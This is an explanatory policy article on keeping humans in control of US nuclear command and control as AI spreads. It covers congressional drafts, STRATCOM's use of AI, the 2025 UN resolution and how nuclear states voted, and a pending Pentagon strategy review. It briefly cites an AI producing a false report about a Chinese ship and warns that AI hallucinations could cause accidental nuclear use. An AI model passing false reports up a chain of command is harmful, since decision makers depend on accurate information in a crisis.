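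The same draft would turn "human judgment" into practical requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. These safeguards could make human control meaningful, although it's uncertain how many would apply to nuclear warning software. The testing would also be extra work at a time when, by Liang's account, the Pentagon wants to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

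The House committee's version is much less specific. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous systems and consider many of the same issues. Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress, which was still working on the bill in early December.

### Analysis and authority at Strategic Command

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) has been open about wanting AI. In October 2024 its commander, General Anthony Cotton, told an intelligence conference in Omaha that advanced systems could inform commanders faster and more efficiently. He added that AI must never make the decisions and that a human decision maker must always remain in the loop.

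Cotton was distinguishing analysis, in which software helps people sort through sensor readings and intelligence, from the authority to order a launch. The Commission had made the same distinction, so news that STRATCOM is "using AI" is not evidence that the United States has broken its commitment.

The 2022 commitment also covers critical actions that inform the President, so STRATCOM probably keeps to it only if analysts check what the software reports before it goes up the chain of command. Outsiders don't know whether analysts always do this.

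Cotton also called for research into how AI might influence nuclear decisions indirectly. This is a serious worry because most nuclear warning and communications equipment also serves ordinary military operations. A false report like the one AI produced about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 could reach a President in a nuclear crisis even if STRATCOM had kept AI out of every system it controls.

Since then, the Pentagon has loosened its approach to military AI in general. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, it took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In his June memorandum, Trump also told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09,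 its main policy on autonomous weapons.

None of these steps was about nuclear launch, and no official has suggested automating it. But "any lawful use" makes the weakness of section 1638 matter more. If suppliers can insist only on legal limits, one that objected to its model being part of a launch system would have to cite a law forbidding it. The 2022 sentence is a policy, and section 1638 is only a statement of what should not happen. The Senate's draft would give the supplier a clear prohibition.

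### A "no" vote at the United Nations

On December 1, 2025, the United States voted against UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, which demanded human control over nuclear command. The resolution was the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and does not bind governments.

Mexico had introduced the draft after consultations that began in July. Its representative stressed that the draft would cost the UN nothing and create no new mechanism, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

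The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also asks them to put those policies into practice and, as far as national security allows, voluntarily tell other countries how they are doing so.

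None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The table gives their votes and the reasons reported by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

| State | Vote | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | The text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |
| United Kingdom | Against | Same as the United States |
| France | Against | Same as the United States |
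| Russia | Against | The nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first |
| Israel | Against | None |
| North Korea | Against | None |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside NC3 and differences in how states run and disclose their systems |
| India | Abstained | None |

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists India among the countries that explained their votes in the Assembly's disarmament committee, but doesn't summarize India's explanation. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

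The votes of Britain and France are good evidence that the American vote was not a retreat from the 2022 promise. Both countries have their own commitments to human control, which the resolution notes with approval. They voted "no" alongside the United States, for the same stated reason, without abandoning those commitments. A Democratic administration might well have voted the same way.

Their complaint about the text was accurate. The resolution mentions benefits of AI only for disarmament, such as helping to verify that countries have given up weapons, and doesn't mention that AI might make missile warnings more reliable. The omission probably reflects a real disagreement. Mexico argued that governments should avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of military AI altogether, as quoted in the *First Committee Monitor*, published by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will.

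The demand is also broader than the 2022 promise because it covers whole systems, not just critical actions. A government could worry that it would apply even to an infrared satellite that filters its own readings.

The objecting states could have made it clearer that they accepted the principle. In the disarmament committee and again in the full Assembly, countries voted separately on two paragraphs. One warned that AI's technical limits could produce "hallucinations" and lead to accidental nuclear use, and the other put the subject on the agenda for 2026. They did not vote separately on the demand for human control, so the United States never had to accept or reject it on its own. The objecting states could also have abstained, as China did while making similar complaints.

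Some commentators attribute the American vote to hostility to the UN. The best evidence is the pledge in the United States' *Explanation of vote* to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", but that passage is about a companion resolution on military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). In the 2025 committee vote, only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined it in opposition.

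Britain and France objected to the nuclear text but didn't oppose the general resolution, so they had no objection in principle to the UN discussing military AI. The Trump administration shared their objection to the nuclear text and also opposed a UN role, which probably made it easier to vote "no" than to abstain. In the same explanation, it said it would welcome talks with other countries on military AI outside the UN.

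The United States' vote against the resolution is compatible with the 2022 policy, but it fits badly with the Commission's advice to press other nuclear powers for public commitments. The resolution asked nuclear-weapon states without such policies to publish them, and urged more declarations like the one Biden and Xi had made in Lima. Russia, the most obvious target of the request, also voted against the resolution.

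The resolution's preamble also attributes the promise of human involvement in "informing and executing" nuclear decisions to France and Britain alone, although the United States had made the same promise with them in 2022. It cites the United States only for the narrower Lima statement. The drafters may have wanted to avoid mentioning the same country twice, but a diplomat reading the preamble would think the United States had promised less than it had.

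RSIS calls the resolution a "stepping stone" that gives countries a place to keep discussing what human control means, and thinks the nuclear powers opposed it because even a nonbinding text can create expectations. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), a commentary from an Indian think tank, describes it as a cautious step limited by rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. No nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, so ORF's view looks closer to the truth for now.

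The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of the session that opened in September 2026. The agenda item allows for another resolution but doesn't require one. No report of a second vote seems to have appeared by early December.

### A review without the usual name

The future of the 2022 sentence may depend on a "nuclear strategy review" that the Pentagon is still preparing. The Pentagon decided early in 2026 to conduct it in place of a more formal Nuclear Posture Review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, leads the review.

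The review was still forthcoming in early August. *Donald Trump Will Soon Have New Ways to Start a Nuclear War* (Cirincione, 2026), a strongly critical commentary, still described the plans as secret and in preparation on September 21. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a result since then, so it has neither repeated nor replaced the promise to keep a human in the loop. The Biden administration's review remains the most recent formal one.

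The change of format could matter because a strategy review may not produce the same kind of public document. If the review doesn't mention human control, foreign officials won't know whether the Pentagon thought the principle too obvious to repeat or no longer wanted to be bound by it. The principle could also remain in guidance on nuclear employment, most of which is secret. The 2022 review informed such guidance, which the Pentagon updated in 2024.

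The known details of the review concern targets and weapons. The Arms Control Association, citing an NBC News report, says that Colby wants less emphasis on "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy as many of an enemy's nuclear weapons as possible before the enemy can launch them. He also wants more credible options for using tactical nuclear weapons in a regional war.

The first change could do more to discourage automated launches abroad than any restatement of the American promise. The association argues that damage limitation gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, before American weapons can destroy theirs. Fear of such a strike also led to Perimeter. If the United States gave up the ability to carry one out, Russia and China would have less reason to want a machine that retaliates for them. But changing the emphasis in a document wouldn't remove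 the missiles that worry them, and Colby reportedly doesn't intend to eliminate the requirement.

The second change would make the exact wording of any new promise more important. The association strongly opposes more tactical weapons because it thinks they would make nuclear war more likely. These weapons would also put nuclear decisions in the middle of a fast conventional war, in which AI might already be finding targets and suggesting strikes. The 2022 promise applies "in all cases", so it covers a single small weapon as well as an all-out exchange.

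The administration could weaken the commitment by borrowing language for its new strategy from the Lima statement or the Senate's draft ban, which cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The strategy would then drop the promise of human involvement before and after that decision, though most people would probably take it as a reaffirmation.
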